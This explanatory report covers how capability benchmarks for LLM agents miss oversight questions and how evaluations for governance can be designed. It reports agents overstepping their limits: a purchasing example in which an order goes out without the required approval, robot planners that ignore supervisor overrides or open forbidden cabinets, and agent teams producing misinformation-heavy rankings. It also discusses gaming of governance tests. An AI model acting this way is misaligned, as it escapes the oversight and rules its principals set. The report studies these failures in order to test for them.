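# What Capability Benchmarks for LLM Agents Leave Unmeasured, and How to Design Evaluations for Oversight

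## How multi-step agents work and how benchmarks score them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using software tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a company's ordering system. Developers compare agents with capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a method for scoring whether, or how well, the agent completed it. A high score is evidence that the agent can do the work. Someone who has to approve the agent's use or supervise it day to day also needs to know whether it followed its rules during the task and, if it broke one, whether a person could have noticed in time. A governance-focused evaluation is a test designed to answer those questions and inform a decision about the system's use.

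### The loop and the harness

A language model by itself turns text into more text. To let it act, a developer wraps it in a program that sends it the task, instructions and a description of the available tools. The model's output may contain a tool call, a structured request such as a search query or a database command. The program runs the call, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model, which produces its next step. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit on time or cost. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) trace this pattern to ReAct, a 2023 method that alternates written reasoning, actions and observations, and judge that it still underlies most agents.

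The harness, which many researchers call a scaffold, is the program around the model. It builds the model's input at every step, runs the tool calls and controls when the run stops. It can also hold a tool call until a person approves it. The same model can therefore behave quite differently in two harnesses. A company deploys a whole agent system, which consists of one or more models together with the software, tools, permissions and people they work with.

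A run leaves behind a trajectory, the full ordered record of messages, tool calls, results and changes of state. The trajectory usually holds more than the model has in front of it at any one step, and a little notation from Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, makes the difference clear. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $x_t$ and has a memory $m_t$, from which it retrieves the context for this step:

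$$c_t = \phi(x_t, m_t)$$

It reasons from $x_t$ and $c_t$, plans towards its goal $g$, and takes an action $u_t$. The tool returns a result $o_t$, and the agent updates its memory:

$$m_{t+1} = \psi(m_t, h_t), \quad \text{where } h_t = (x_t, u_t, o_t)$$

Suppose a company gives the agent a rule that the model could not have learned in training. The rule can influence $u_t$ only if it appears in the goal, the observation or the retrieved context. If the update $\psi$ drops the rule and nothing restores it, every later step runs without it, even though the trajectory still contains the original instruction.

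### Handoffs, compaction and a purchasing example

Developers often divide a job among several agents because, according to Qi and colleagues, one large task can require so many different skills that a single agent's instructions and aims start to conflict and its limited context fills up. Each agent in a team has a narrower role and its own input. Work passes between them in handoffs, which are written messages that give the next agent or stage what it needs. But a small early error, such as an invented fact or a message sent to the wrong place, can spread through later rounds until its source is hard to trace.

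In an invented example, a company needs 30 monitors for a new office. The office manager asks a research agent to find 27-inch screens with a three-year warranty, delivered by 1 March, at the lowest total price. The request includes a company rule that a human must approve any purchase above 10,000 dollars before the order goes out. The research agent compares suppliers and writes a summary for a drafting agent. The drafting agent turns that summary into a purchase order and sends it, with a short covering summary, to a buying agent, which places the order through the ordering system. Only the research agent receives the manager's original request.

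A careful developer would repeat the rule in all three sets of instructions or make the ordering system refuse large orders that lack an approval. The example leaves out both protections so that whether the agents follow the rule depends entirely on the written summaries.

The approval rule is a constraint, meaning an instruction or established finding that limits what an agent may do next. Constraint loss occurs when a handoff or summary drops a constraint or weakens it into advice. Rewriting the rule as "Finance may like to see larger orders" would count as constraint loss, because a buying agent could ignore that sentence without disobeying anything.

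A single agent can also lose a rule. Models accept only a limited amount of text at once, and a long run can exceed the limit. Many harnesses handle this by compaction, which replaces the agent's earlier history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. If the research agent reads sixty supplier pages, the manager's instructions may be in the early history that the harness condenses. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a planned variant called Context-Folding, in which an agent opens a separate branch for a subtask and collapses it into a concise summary afterward. Compaction resembles a handoff from an agent to its own later steps. Even if a log file preserves the full trajectory, the model works from the summary.

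### How benchmarks grade a run

Benchmarks usually grade programming tasks with unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. SWE-bench, one of the most widely cited agent benchmarks, gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project and lets it edit the code. The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the edit and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. It counts the task as solved if all of these tests pass.

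When an agent's job is to change records, such as bookings or orders, a benchmark's designer can specify what the database should contain at the end, and a program checks the actual contents against that. In the monitor example, the expected state might be a single order with the right supplier, 30 units and a delivery date before 1 March. An agent that reaches this state after many unnecessary steps gets the same score as one that reaches it directly.

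Reports, designs and conversations have no single correct final state, so a person or another model grades them with a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen et al., 2025) cites MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scored open-ended dialogues, and BiGGenBench, which has separate criteria for each item. A rubric can also cover the agent's conduct if it includes a criterion for conduct and the grader receives the trajectory.

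Unit tests and database comparisons normally yield endpoint scores, based only on the final answer, action or state of the run. So does a rubric when the grader sees just the finished work. (Tests and graders can also be plain wrong, which is a separate problem.)

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of agent ability expresses many pass-or-fail results as a length of human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It then pairs a model with a harness, adjusts the combination on a small set of practice tasks, and runs it six times on each task in a larger set. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have success criteria that a program can check. People review the runs that look like cheating.

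From these results METR fits a curve for each model, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve gives the probability of success on a task that takes a human a time $T$, and it has the logistic form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \ln T)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the fitted numbers. The probability equals one half where $a = b \ln T$, so the 50 percent time horizon is $T_{50} = e^{a/b}$. Asking for success four times out of five gives a shorter horizon, $T_{80} = e^{(a - \ln 4)/b}$.

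In March 2025 the leading model's 50 percent horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year.

A 27-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can safely run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. They also don't have an even chance of success on every task near the horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length METR found that it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project,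 such as a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knew the codebase would probably be quicker.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same multiple of human time can also represent different increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how human time converts into difficulty for a model. Difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, so a jump from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30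 minutes to five hours.

### What the scores are good for

Benchmarks let a developer give two models the same tasks and see which completes more of them. Repeated over several years, they show how fast the field is moving, and Ni and colleagues add that they help developers find technical bottlenecks. For these uses, a test must be applied the same way each time and detect real differences, but its score doesn't have to describe a workplace in full.

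By late 2026, agents differ greatly from those of a year earlier and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Models are weaker where success depends on judgement. METR also asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check an answer and developers can therefore train models on the result.

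Rankings can also shift when tasks are messier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Astra averaged 65 percent against the employee standard, 17 points behind Fable.

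Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents do in practice. At 80 percent reliability, the horizons Naam extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than the horizon in OpenAI's data on its internal use and 41 times longer than the horizon in Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which uses Epoch's index instead of METR's direct measurements. Still, the direction of the gap is consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks, and markedly worse when graders judge the work as a whole.

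METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note on the measure's limitations that its task suite at the time contained nothing involving multi-turn interaction with a human. The suite therefore left out interactions relevant to oversight, such as asking a manager for approval and waiting for the reply.

### Full marks without the rule

At the invented company, the research agent finds that the cheapest qualifying monitor costs 410 dollars, so 30 cost 12,300 dollars. It sends the drafting agent a summary with the supplier, model, price, warranty and a delivery date of 24 February, but leaves out the approval rule. The drafting agent writes a purchase order that accurately reflects the summary, and the buying agent places it without any human approval.

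The run gets full marks on the database comparison because the database contains one order with the right supplier, quantity and date. Unit tests on the order form would also pass, since the fields are complete and the total is 30 times the unit price. A rubric for the research summary might require a comparison of several suppliers and a justified recommendation, and the summary has both. If METR's method included this task, the run would count as a success in the curve.

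The obvious fix is to grade compliance with the rule as well. TravelPlanner, a 2024 test of multi-day itineraries, counts a plan as successful only if it meets all its constraints. Albayaydh and colleagues report that 0.6 percent of GPT-4's plans did so, though it satisfied individual constraints far more often. The purchasing benchmark could likewise require that any order above 10,000 dollars have an approval dated before it, so that the run above would correctly fail.

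But suppose the supplier had cut its price to 320 dollars. The order would then come to 9,600 dollars and need no approval, so the run would also pass the improved check, even though the research agent's summary still omitted the rule. If the company later orders 45 monitors at that price through the same three agents, and the summary omits the rule again, an order for 14,400 dollars can go out without approval.

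The approval check can also pass for the wrong reason. A buying agent that never received the company's rule might still ask a person about a $12,300 order out of a general caution learned in training. The database would contain a valid approval, but the same agent might not ask about a $10,500 order. An evaluator has to read the trajectory and compare the research agent's instructions with the message it passed on to tell whether the buying agent received the rule.

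## Deciding what an evaluation for oversight must establish

The first step in designing an evaluation is to write down the decision the results will inform, who will make it, and the claim the evidence has to support. Reading trajectories is slow, and an evaluator who starts without a question will find many oddities without reaching a conclusion.

### Starting from the decision

Suppose the finance director at the invented company must decide whether the three purchasing agents may use the live ordering system. The director can permit this, limit it by having a person release every order, or stop it. The claim to test might read: "As configured, these agents don't place orders above 10,000 dollars without a recorded approval, even when a summary has omitted the approval rule, and the purchasing manager finds out about the omission before the next order."

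That sentence already settles a good deal of the design. The evaluator has to run the company's own three agents and include runs where a summary really does drop the rule. The purchasing manager has to take part too, because the agents' log can't show whether a person would have noticed. (The director will also have to say how many failures are tolerable, since no finite number of runs can prove that something never happens.)

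The word "evaluation" causes some confusion here. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI developers use it for a technical test of what a system can do, while in risk management it means deciding whether a risk is acceptable or needs treatment. The finance director has to make that decision, with the test score as one input.

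*READY or Not* (2026) presents a method for deploying agents in companies that includes the choice of oversight policy in the evaluation. The user sets a reliability target, looks for the policy that meets it at the lowest operating cost, and then checks on held-out data whether that choice has statistical support. Capability benchmarks are used in this process as evidence about the tasks.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each consequential claim. The provider supplies evidence of capabilities and known limitations, the deploying organisation justifies the use in its own setting, and a designated assessor checks whether the evidence supports that use. Where feasible, they set the standard of evidence before testing. The standard depends on how severe and reversible the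 errors are and on the alternatives, so no single accuracy threshold suits every case.

When results are ambiguous, the same proposal usefully recommends asking whether one action makes sense under every credible reading. If the purchasing tests can't settle whether the agents lose the rule in 1 percent or 5 percent of runs, the director may still conclude that a person should release every order, since that limit is sensible at either rate.

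### Which system, under which conditions

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same agent benchmark. If both ran in the same harness with the same budget, the gap supports a claim about the models in that harness. If each ran inside its own specially tuned agent, the gap is between two whole systems, and we can't attribute the four points to the models. A third design tests whether a result holds up by keeping the candidate fixed and changing its surroundings in ways announced beforehand. Zhu and colleagues want every report of a score to state what the candidate is, which components were fixed or varied, whether the result is a comparison or a robustness claim, and which other results it can fairly be compared with.

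How a harness manages memory can affect an evaluation's results, which matters for oversight. In a long run, one harness may cut off the oldest messages while another uses compaction, and a model that succeeds when a key observation is in its context may fail once that observation is removed. Someone comparing models should hold the memory policy constant, but the finance director needs results for the policy the company will use.

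An evaluation for oversight must also cover the system's permissions and the people who approve its actions, which benchmarks rarely do. *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for agents, separates the ability to use tools from tool governance, which covers what an agent may call, with what inputs and with whose approval. It finds that the benchmark families it examined seldom make this distinction. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), current benchmarks also don't check whether authority stays within its limits when one agent delegates to another.

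| | Capability benchmark | Governance-focused evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A model, usually in a standard harness | A configured system, with its permissions and overseers |
| Method | An endpoint score | Inspection of the trajectory after the evaluator plants faults |
| Purpose | Ranking | A decision to permit, limit or stop |
| Monitor example | Does the database contain one correct order? | If the research summary omits the approval rule, does the order still wait for a person? |

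A planted fault is a problem that the evaluator introduces on purpose, such as deleting the approval rule from a summary. Without planted faults, an evaluator might read hundreds of runs in which the rule is present and learn nothing about what happens when it is missing. The table describes typical cases, but some tests fit more than one column. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), for instance, grades both the changes an agent makes to customer records and whether those changes comply with policy.

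### Why a model's own results are not enough

The best evidence for testing the whole system comes from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model.

Ten of the 12 tasks took place in a simulated consultancy, where agents with roles such as research director or web-search intern emailed one another and wrote a proposal for a client. Each client request drew on a real enforcement action by a US federal agency. In one request, a bank wanted higher lending profits and noted that its most profitable customers were often poorer households that kept extending their loans. In the other two tasks, a project manager divided programming work among coding agents, which built a news recommender in one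 task and a system for deciding which patients with possible sepsis to treat in the other.

Model graders gave the proposals a score for business value and an "ethics score" for adherence to the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. For the software, the researchers ran the finished code and measured either article views and misinformation or treatment costs and missed sepsis cases.

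With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Single agents led by 2.92 points on the consultancy's seven-point ethics scale. Some of that lead came from refusals, which earned high ethics marks and were more common among single agents, but the lead was still 2.27 points without them. In a sample of 74 proposals, human raters who didn't know which system had written each one also scored single agents higher, with averages of 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams on a scale from 0 to 1. Only one person rated each proposal, so agreement between raters couldn't be measured.

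The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent split the job into narrow subtasks, and constraints it didn't write into a subtask tended to be lost. Agents that raised ethical concerns by email got no response, and their colleagues later stopped writing to them. In one news run, an agent promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the articles most likely to be misinformation first. Misinformation made up 88 percent of that team's top 50 articles, compared with 20 percent for the single agent.

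A better model might have solved the problem, so Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5. They fitted

$$\text{score} = \beta_1 M + \beta_2 N + \beta_3 MN + \text{task effects}$$

where $M$ is 1 for a team and $N$ is 1 for the newer model. The team's ethics penalty is $\beta_1$ with the old model and $\beta_1 + \beta_3$ with the new one. On the 0-to-1 scale it shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task it stayed at 0.142, because single agents and teams improved by the same amount. Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps like those of Opus 4.1. The two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics either way, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to format their emails correctly.

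All five models date from 2025, so these figures don't describe the systems of late 2026. Adhering to a broad constitution is also different from obeying a purchasing limit. The more modest finding that carries over is that the effect of putting a model into a team depended on both the model and the task, and nobody could have predicted it from the single-agent scores. Reid and colleagues make the general point that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group.

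### Seven dimensions of governance

If task success isn't enough, the evaluator needs a list of other things to test. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, offer one of the most developed. They wrote it for robots, but most of it applies to software agents as well. It has seven dimensions:

- Unauthorised actions: does the system use only what current policy allows? A robot may be able to open a door that it has no permission to open.
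- Drift: does it stay within its limits when sensors degrade or responses slow down?
- Recovery: does it handle a failure safely and at the right level, retrying a missed grasp but escalating a problem it can't fix?
- Policy portability: do rules that worked in one setting, such as a simulator, still hold in another, such as a public building?
- Upgrades: does it notice that a component has changed and recheck its plan and permissions?
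- Human override: how quickly can a person step in, and does the system comply?
- Audit completeness: does the record show who requested an action, who authorised it and which checks took place?

In their worked example, a kitchen robot has to move a mug from the counter to the table, but can't see it. The mug might be in a cabinet that the robot may open only with a supervisor's approval. One planner opens the cabinet anyway. Another asks, gets approval after 1.2 seconds and then opens it. Both deliver the mug. The benchmark's score for unauthorised actions is

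$$G_{\text{cap}} = \frac{(1-U) + (1-B) + (1-T)}{3}$$

where $U$ is the share of actions that were unauthorised, $B$ is a scaled count of bypassed blocks and $T$ is the rate of actions outside the system's trusted scope. The first planner made one unauthorised call in four, so with $U = 0.25$, $B = 1$ and $T = 0$ it scores 0.58. The second scores 1.

Qin and colleagues then ran four planners through 125 scenarios in a household simulator, with 25 each for unauthorised actions, drift, recovery, upgrades and human override. The overall governance score ranges from 0 to 1.

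| Planner | Task success | Governance score | Supervisor's interventions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues task success only | 89.6% | 0.58 | 0% |
| Chooses the actions it rates most feasible | 89.6% | 0.72 | 0% |
| Writes its own control code | 88.0% | 0.64 | 56% |
| Has an added governance filter | 69.6% | 0.94 | 100% |

Three planners look interchangeable on task success but differ clearly on governance. The most telling results come from the override scenarios, where the first two planners missed every instruction from the supervisor and scored 100 percent for task success, while the filtered planner caught every instruction and scored 52 percent. An endpoint score can therefore be higher for a robot that carries on after a supervisor tells it to stop.

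The pilot has several gaps. All four planners scored at least 0.997 on recovery, which the researchers take as a sign that the recovery scenarios were too easy. The feasibility-based and code-writing planners are simplified imitations of published designs. Audit completeness had no scenarios of its own, and the tests for policy portability and for fleets of robots have been designed but have no results yet. No one has shown that a higher governance score predicts fewer incidents in use.

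Qin and colleagues also distinguish operational governance, which is how a system behaves in recorded tests, from institutional governance, which is whether the organisation has the processes to deploy it responsibly. Their benchmark covers only operational governance. The purchasing agents could correctly escalate every large order to a manager who is on leave and has no deputy. This would not lower the agents' score in any recorded test, so the finance director has to check staffing and procedures separately.

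### Is governance a separate axis?

Researchers disagree about whether oversight needs its own kind of test. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, call governance a "fundamentally orthogonal axis" to achieving a task. Their AgentBound software checks each action an agent proposes against three things: the agent's permissions, rules signed by its owner, and the target website's declaration of what the action does and whether it is reversible. The strictest of the three verdicts applies, so if one check denies an action, the others can't allow it.

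The accompanying benchmark, AgentBound-Bench, excludes the language model's own choices. Each scenario specifies an action and the policies that apply to it, which fixes the correct verdict in advance. One of its main measures is the escape rate, the share of violations that the system executes. The benchmark would also switch the sources of authority on and off to measure what each contributes. Kaul and colleagues have so far only designed the benchmark and have not published any results from it.

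Others would add measures to capability tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) scores business agents on cost, speed, reliability and policy adherence as well as accuracy. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, describes compliance with approval workflows as a challenge in testing business agents. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) screened more than 1,300 papers for benchmarks that would suit government work. Their criteria were realistic public-sector tasks that depend on one another, with cost and fairness reported. None met every criterion, and 77.6 percent reported neither cost nor fairness. They propose building better benchmarks. A language model did most of the labelling, and it agreed poorly with human readers on whether a benchmark's tasks formed a connected process.

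ST-WebAgentBench, an extended benchmark for web agents, counts a task as complete under policy only if the agent finished it without breaking any rules. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reports that agents completed 24.3 percent of tasks but only 15.0 percent under policy, so about 38 percent of the completed tasks involved a violation.

Much of the dispute is about what "orthogonal" means. The evidence so far supports treating task completion and rule compliance as different questions, but it suggests that the two do not vary independently. In the robot pilot, the governance filter lowered task success by 20 percentage points. *CRM-Agent-Bench* repeats a warning from earlier research that general ability can distort measures of safety. For example, an agent too weak to reach the order form can appear safe because it never places an unapproved order.

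A related objection is that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway, making separate measures redundant. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that the leading models were still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that reliability measures provided information that accuracy alone did not. This reply could weaken as models improve. The case for testing authority is stronger, because even a very capable agent won't know an approval rule it never received.

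Evaluations should measure task success and rule-following on the same runs and report them separately. A single score of 15 percent for tasks completed within policy could describe a weak agent that breaks no rules or a much stronger one that breaks many. AgentBound-Bench's approach is useful for the narrower purpose of testing the software that guards the ordering system. Even a perfect result would show only that the software applies the rules it was given, not that the company gave it the right ones.

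### Objections to scoring governance

The people who write an evaluation's rules have a large influence on which systems pass. In *EmbodiedGovBench*, the researchers wrote the policy table that defines correct behaviour, and they gave the winning planner a permission checker, a drift detector and a version checker, which match the faults they planted. That planner was therefore likely to win. The researchers respond that the other planners, two of them modelled on outside work, also scored differently from one another, and that the ranking stayed the same under three ways of weighting the scores. The stable ranking is reassuring about the choice of weights, but it doesn't show that the rules are right. They also plan to have independent experts review the policy table.

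The objection is much weaker, though, when a company tests its own system, because the company is entitled to set the purchasing limit and the test measures whether the agents keep to it. A developer could still choose only rules its system already follows, which is a good reason to have someone else write the tests and set the pass mark beforehand.

Systems with poor logs lose marks even if they behave well. Qin and colleagues say this is deliberate, because a system whose workings are hidden is harder to govern. They let simpler systems take a reduced set of tests, and suggest wrapping an opaque model in an external rule checker and logger. A test that a system can't run should be marked as unsupported rather than failed.

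This is a fair answer as long as the scores are reported separately. In the unauthorised-action scenarios, the feasibility-based planner had an unauthorised call rate of 4.7 percent, against 34.1 percent for the planner that pursued only task success, yet both scored zero for audit completeness. Averaging the two measures would obscure this difference in conduct. The finance director may withhold permission because the agents broke the rule or because nobody can tell whether they did, but these problems need different repairs.

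The hardest objection to answer is that developers will train to the test. *EmbodiedGovBench* scores agents on many measures, and about a fifth of its scenarios are dilemmas with no perfect solution, as when one policy forbids using the stove and another allows it. A developer could still learn that the scoring favours the cautious choice. Because an agent could also avoid violations by refusing everything, the benchmark also scores correct use of permissions and successful recovery. Qin and colleagues concede that gaming remains a concern, and their code repository contains all 125 scenarios.

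An evaluator can do better by using tests the developer hasn't seen. The purchasing limit could be 7,500 dollars in one run and 12,000 in another, and the rule could be reworded and moved to a different part of the request. An agent that has only learned to pause at 10,000 dollars would fail these tests.

### Building confidence in stages

After a good result in a simulator, the director must still judge how well it will hold in the office. Reid and colleagues organise this problem around validity, which is whether a test supports the conclusion people draw from it. For the purchasing claim, construct validity depends on whether the test measures loss of the approval rule or just general caution about spending. Content validity depends on whether the test covers the relevant cases, such as orders just over the limit and requests that span several summaries. External validity depends on whether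 the results will hold with real suppliers and staff.

Agreement with an established standard, which researchers call criterion validity, can also support a test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) omitted criterion validity from its review because no such standard existed for what it was assessing. Evaluators of governance are in much the same position, so they have to base their confidence on several weaker kinds of evidence.

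Reid and colleagues propose doing so in four stages, each of which exposes the organisation to a little more harm if something goes wrong:

1. Simple simulations, where the purchasing agents might handle invented orders with the rule removed at different points.
2. A sandbox, meaning an isolated copy of the real environment, with the company's actual tools and permissions but no way to spend money.
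3. A small pilot with real orders and extra human supervision.
4. Full use, with monitoring for known failures and a way for staff to report new ones.

Short simulations can miss behaviour that emerges only after many exchanges, and the extra supervision in a pilot can hide coordination problems that will appear once that supervision is reduced. To allow for what these tests miss, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate $p$ by a safety factor $n$. If the agents lose the rule in 2 percent of simulated runs and the director chooses a factor of 3, the planning figure is 6 percent. The director should be able to defend the factor, because it is a judgement about how far to trust the simulation.

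Changes to the system also make earlier results less informative. Rewording a prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent, so Reid and colleagues advise deliberately rewording prompts during testing to see whether the behaviour changes. They also advise investigating any disagreement between stages before moving on. If the approval rule is kept in every simulated run but lost in the sandbox, where the supplier pages are much longer, the evaluator should find out which step lost it before the company places a real order.

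## Finding where errors enter a multi-step run

To find which step lost the approval rule, an evaluator first needs to list the steps that could have lost it, ideally before running any tests.

### Mapping the system first

The list should include every point where information changes hands. For each point, the evaluator writes down what the receiver can see and which later action depends on it. For the purchasing agents, it might look like this:

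| Where information changes hands | What the receiver can see | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Office manager's request to research agent | The whole request, with the approval rule | The search and the first summary |
| Supplier pages to research agent | Whatever text the search tool returns | The price comparison and the total |
| Compaction of the research agent's history | A summary in place of the early messages | Everything the research agent writes afterwards |
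| Research summary to drafting agent | The summary only | The purchase order and covering summary |
| Purchase order to buying agent | The order and covering summary | Placing the order or stopping for approval |
| Ordering system to purchasing manager | Completed orders and any recorded approvals | Noticing a missing approval before the next order |

A good way to check the list is to work backwards from the action that could do harm. Whether the buying agent may place an order depends on the total, the 10,000-dollar limit and whether someone has approved the purchase. The total comes from the supplier pages, and any agent with the price and quantity can recompute it. The limit comes only from the office manager's request, and it reaches the buying agent only if two written summaries include it, or three if the harness compacts the research agent's history. So the limit is the fact most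 at risk, and the evaluator can see this without running the system.

The list of possible error sources should also include software and people. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) starts its diagnosis of failures with a language model that takes no part in the task. The model reads a description of the system and lists every component where a failure could begin, including hardware, ordinary software and human users.

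*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer grid that crosses eight phases of a run, from setting the goal and permissions to auditing the result, with six kinds of state, such as an agent's knowledge, the messages between agents, and human approvals. Filling in such a grid tends to reveal cases nobody has thought about. In the purchasing example, nobody has decided what should happen if the model provider's service fails halfway through an order.

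The map also needs a version number for each component, because Reid and colleagues advise retesting any agent after a software update.

### Naming the failure

The map shows where errors could enter, and the logs of failed runs show where they did. Much of the research on those logs borrows its vocabulary from MAST, a taxonomy that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025 along with more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. MAST has fourteen failure modes in three groups:

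- Specification and design, which includes disobeying the task's requirements and losing the conversation history.
- Misalignment between agents, which includes withholding information and failing to ask for clarification.
- Verification and stopping, which includes finishing too early and approving wrong work.

Human annotators who applied the modes to the same runs reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But people labelled only a small part of the released traces, and a language model labelled the rest.

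For handoffs in particular, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide a more precise set of labels. They went through 824 execution logs message by message and sorted the errors they found into four types:

- Signal corruption (36.8 percent): the message passes on something false, such as a price of 140 dollars instead of 410.
- Data gap (29.1 percent): the message omits something the receiver needs, such as the approval rule.
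- Referential drift (27.3 percent): two agents use the same words for different things, as when "the cheaper model" means one monitor to the research agent and another to the drafting agent.
- Capability gap (6.8 percent): the work goes to an agent that can't do it, such as a drafting agent that has to judge whether a warranty is enforceable.

The annotators agreed closely here too, with a kappa of 0.84. Data gaps are difficult for a reviewer because every sentence in the message may be true.

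How often a failure label appears is a poor guide to how much damage the failure does. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to successful runs as well as failed ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71 percent of failed runs but also in 59 percent of successful ones. Incorrect verification separated the two groups much better, appearing in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones.

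A label can also suggest the wrong cause. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) looked for examples of agents misjudging what a colleague knew, starting from 423 traces with a misalignment label. They excluded 258 because the "colleague" was a program that only executed code and had no knowledge for the agent to misjudge.

### Assigning blame to a step

Anyone who wants to repair the system also needs to know which step went wrong. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the standard corpus for studying it. The corpus contains 184 failed runs on questions that require research. Of these, 126 come from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled for each question, and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer and other specialists.

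Each run has a label for its decisive error. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace the action of agent $i$ at step $t$ with a correct one and let the later steps adjust, which gives a new run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The error is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total reading the logs and applying this definition. Each was unsure of 15 to 30 percent of the labels, and they settled those cases by discussion.

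Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a language model could find the agent and step responsible for a failure. GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time when it read the whole log at once. When it read one step at a time, it found the right step 14.2 percent of the time, barely better than the roughly 12 percent expected from random guessing. No single method achieved both results. On logs with more than 90 steps, the longest in the study, step accuracy fell almost to zero. The results were more useful in aggregate, since every method correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error across the Magentic-One runs.

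Accuracy has improved a lot since then. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two agents. The first turns the log into a graph, with arrows showing where a later action reused the flawed output of an earlier one. The second starts from a suspicious action and follows the arrows backwards, checking the original log before it blames an earlier action. With Claude Opus 5, this method found the exact step in 55.2 percent of the algorithm-generated runs, the best result so far, and in 29.3 percent of the Magentic-One runs, matching the previous best.

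Opus 5 scored 46.4 and 22.4 percent from the raw log, so much of the progress came from better models. But the log's presentation matters for weaker models. Just grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 20.6 to 48.4 percent on the algorithm-generated runs.

A trained model, *ASCon* (2026), averaged 63.9 percent at identifying the faulty step and 81.6 percent at identifying the responsible agent, but on different data, so the figures aren't comparable. Another approach is to ask the agents themselves. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had each agent review the run and vote privately, the combined vote beat a single outside evaluator in all nine pairings of model and benchmark. Agents that read one another's reviews before voting tended to settle on the same answer, often a wrong one.

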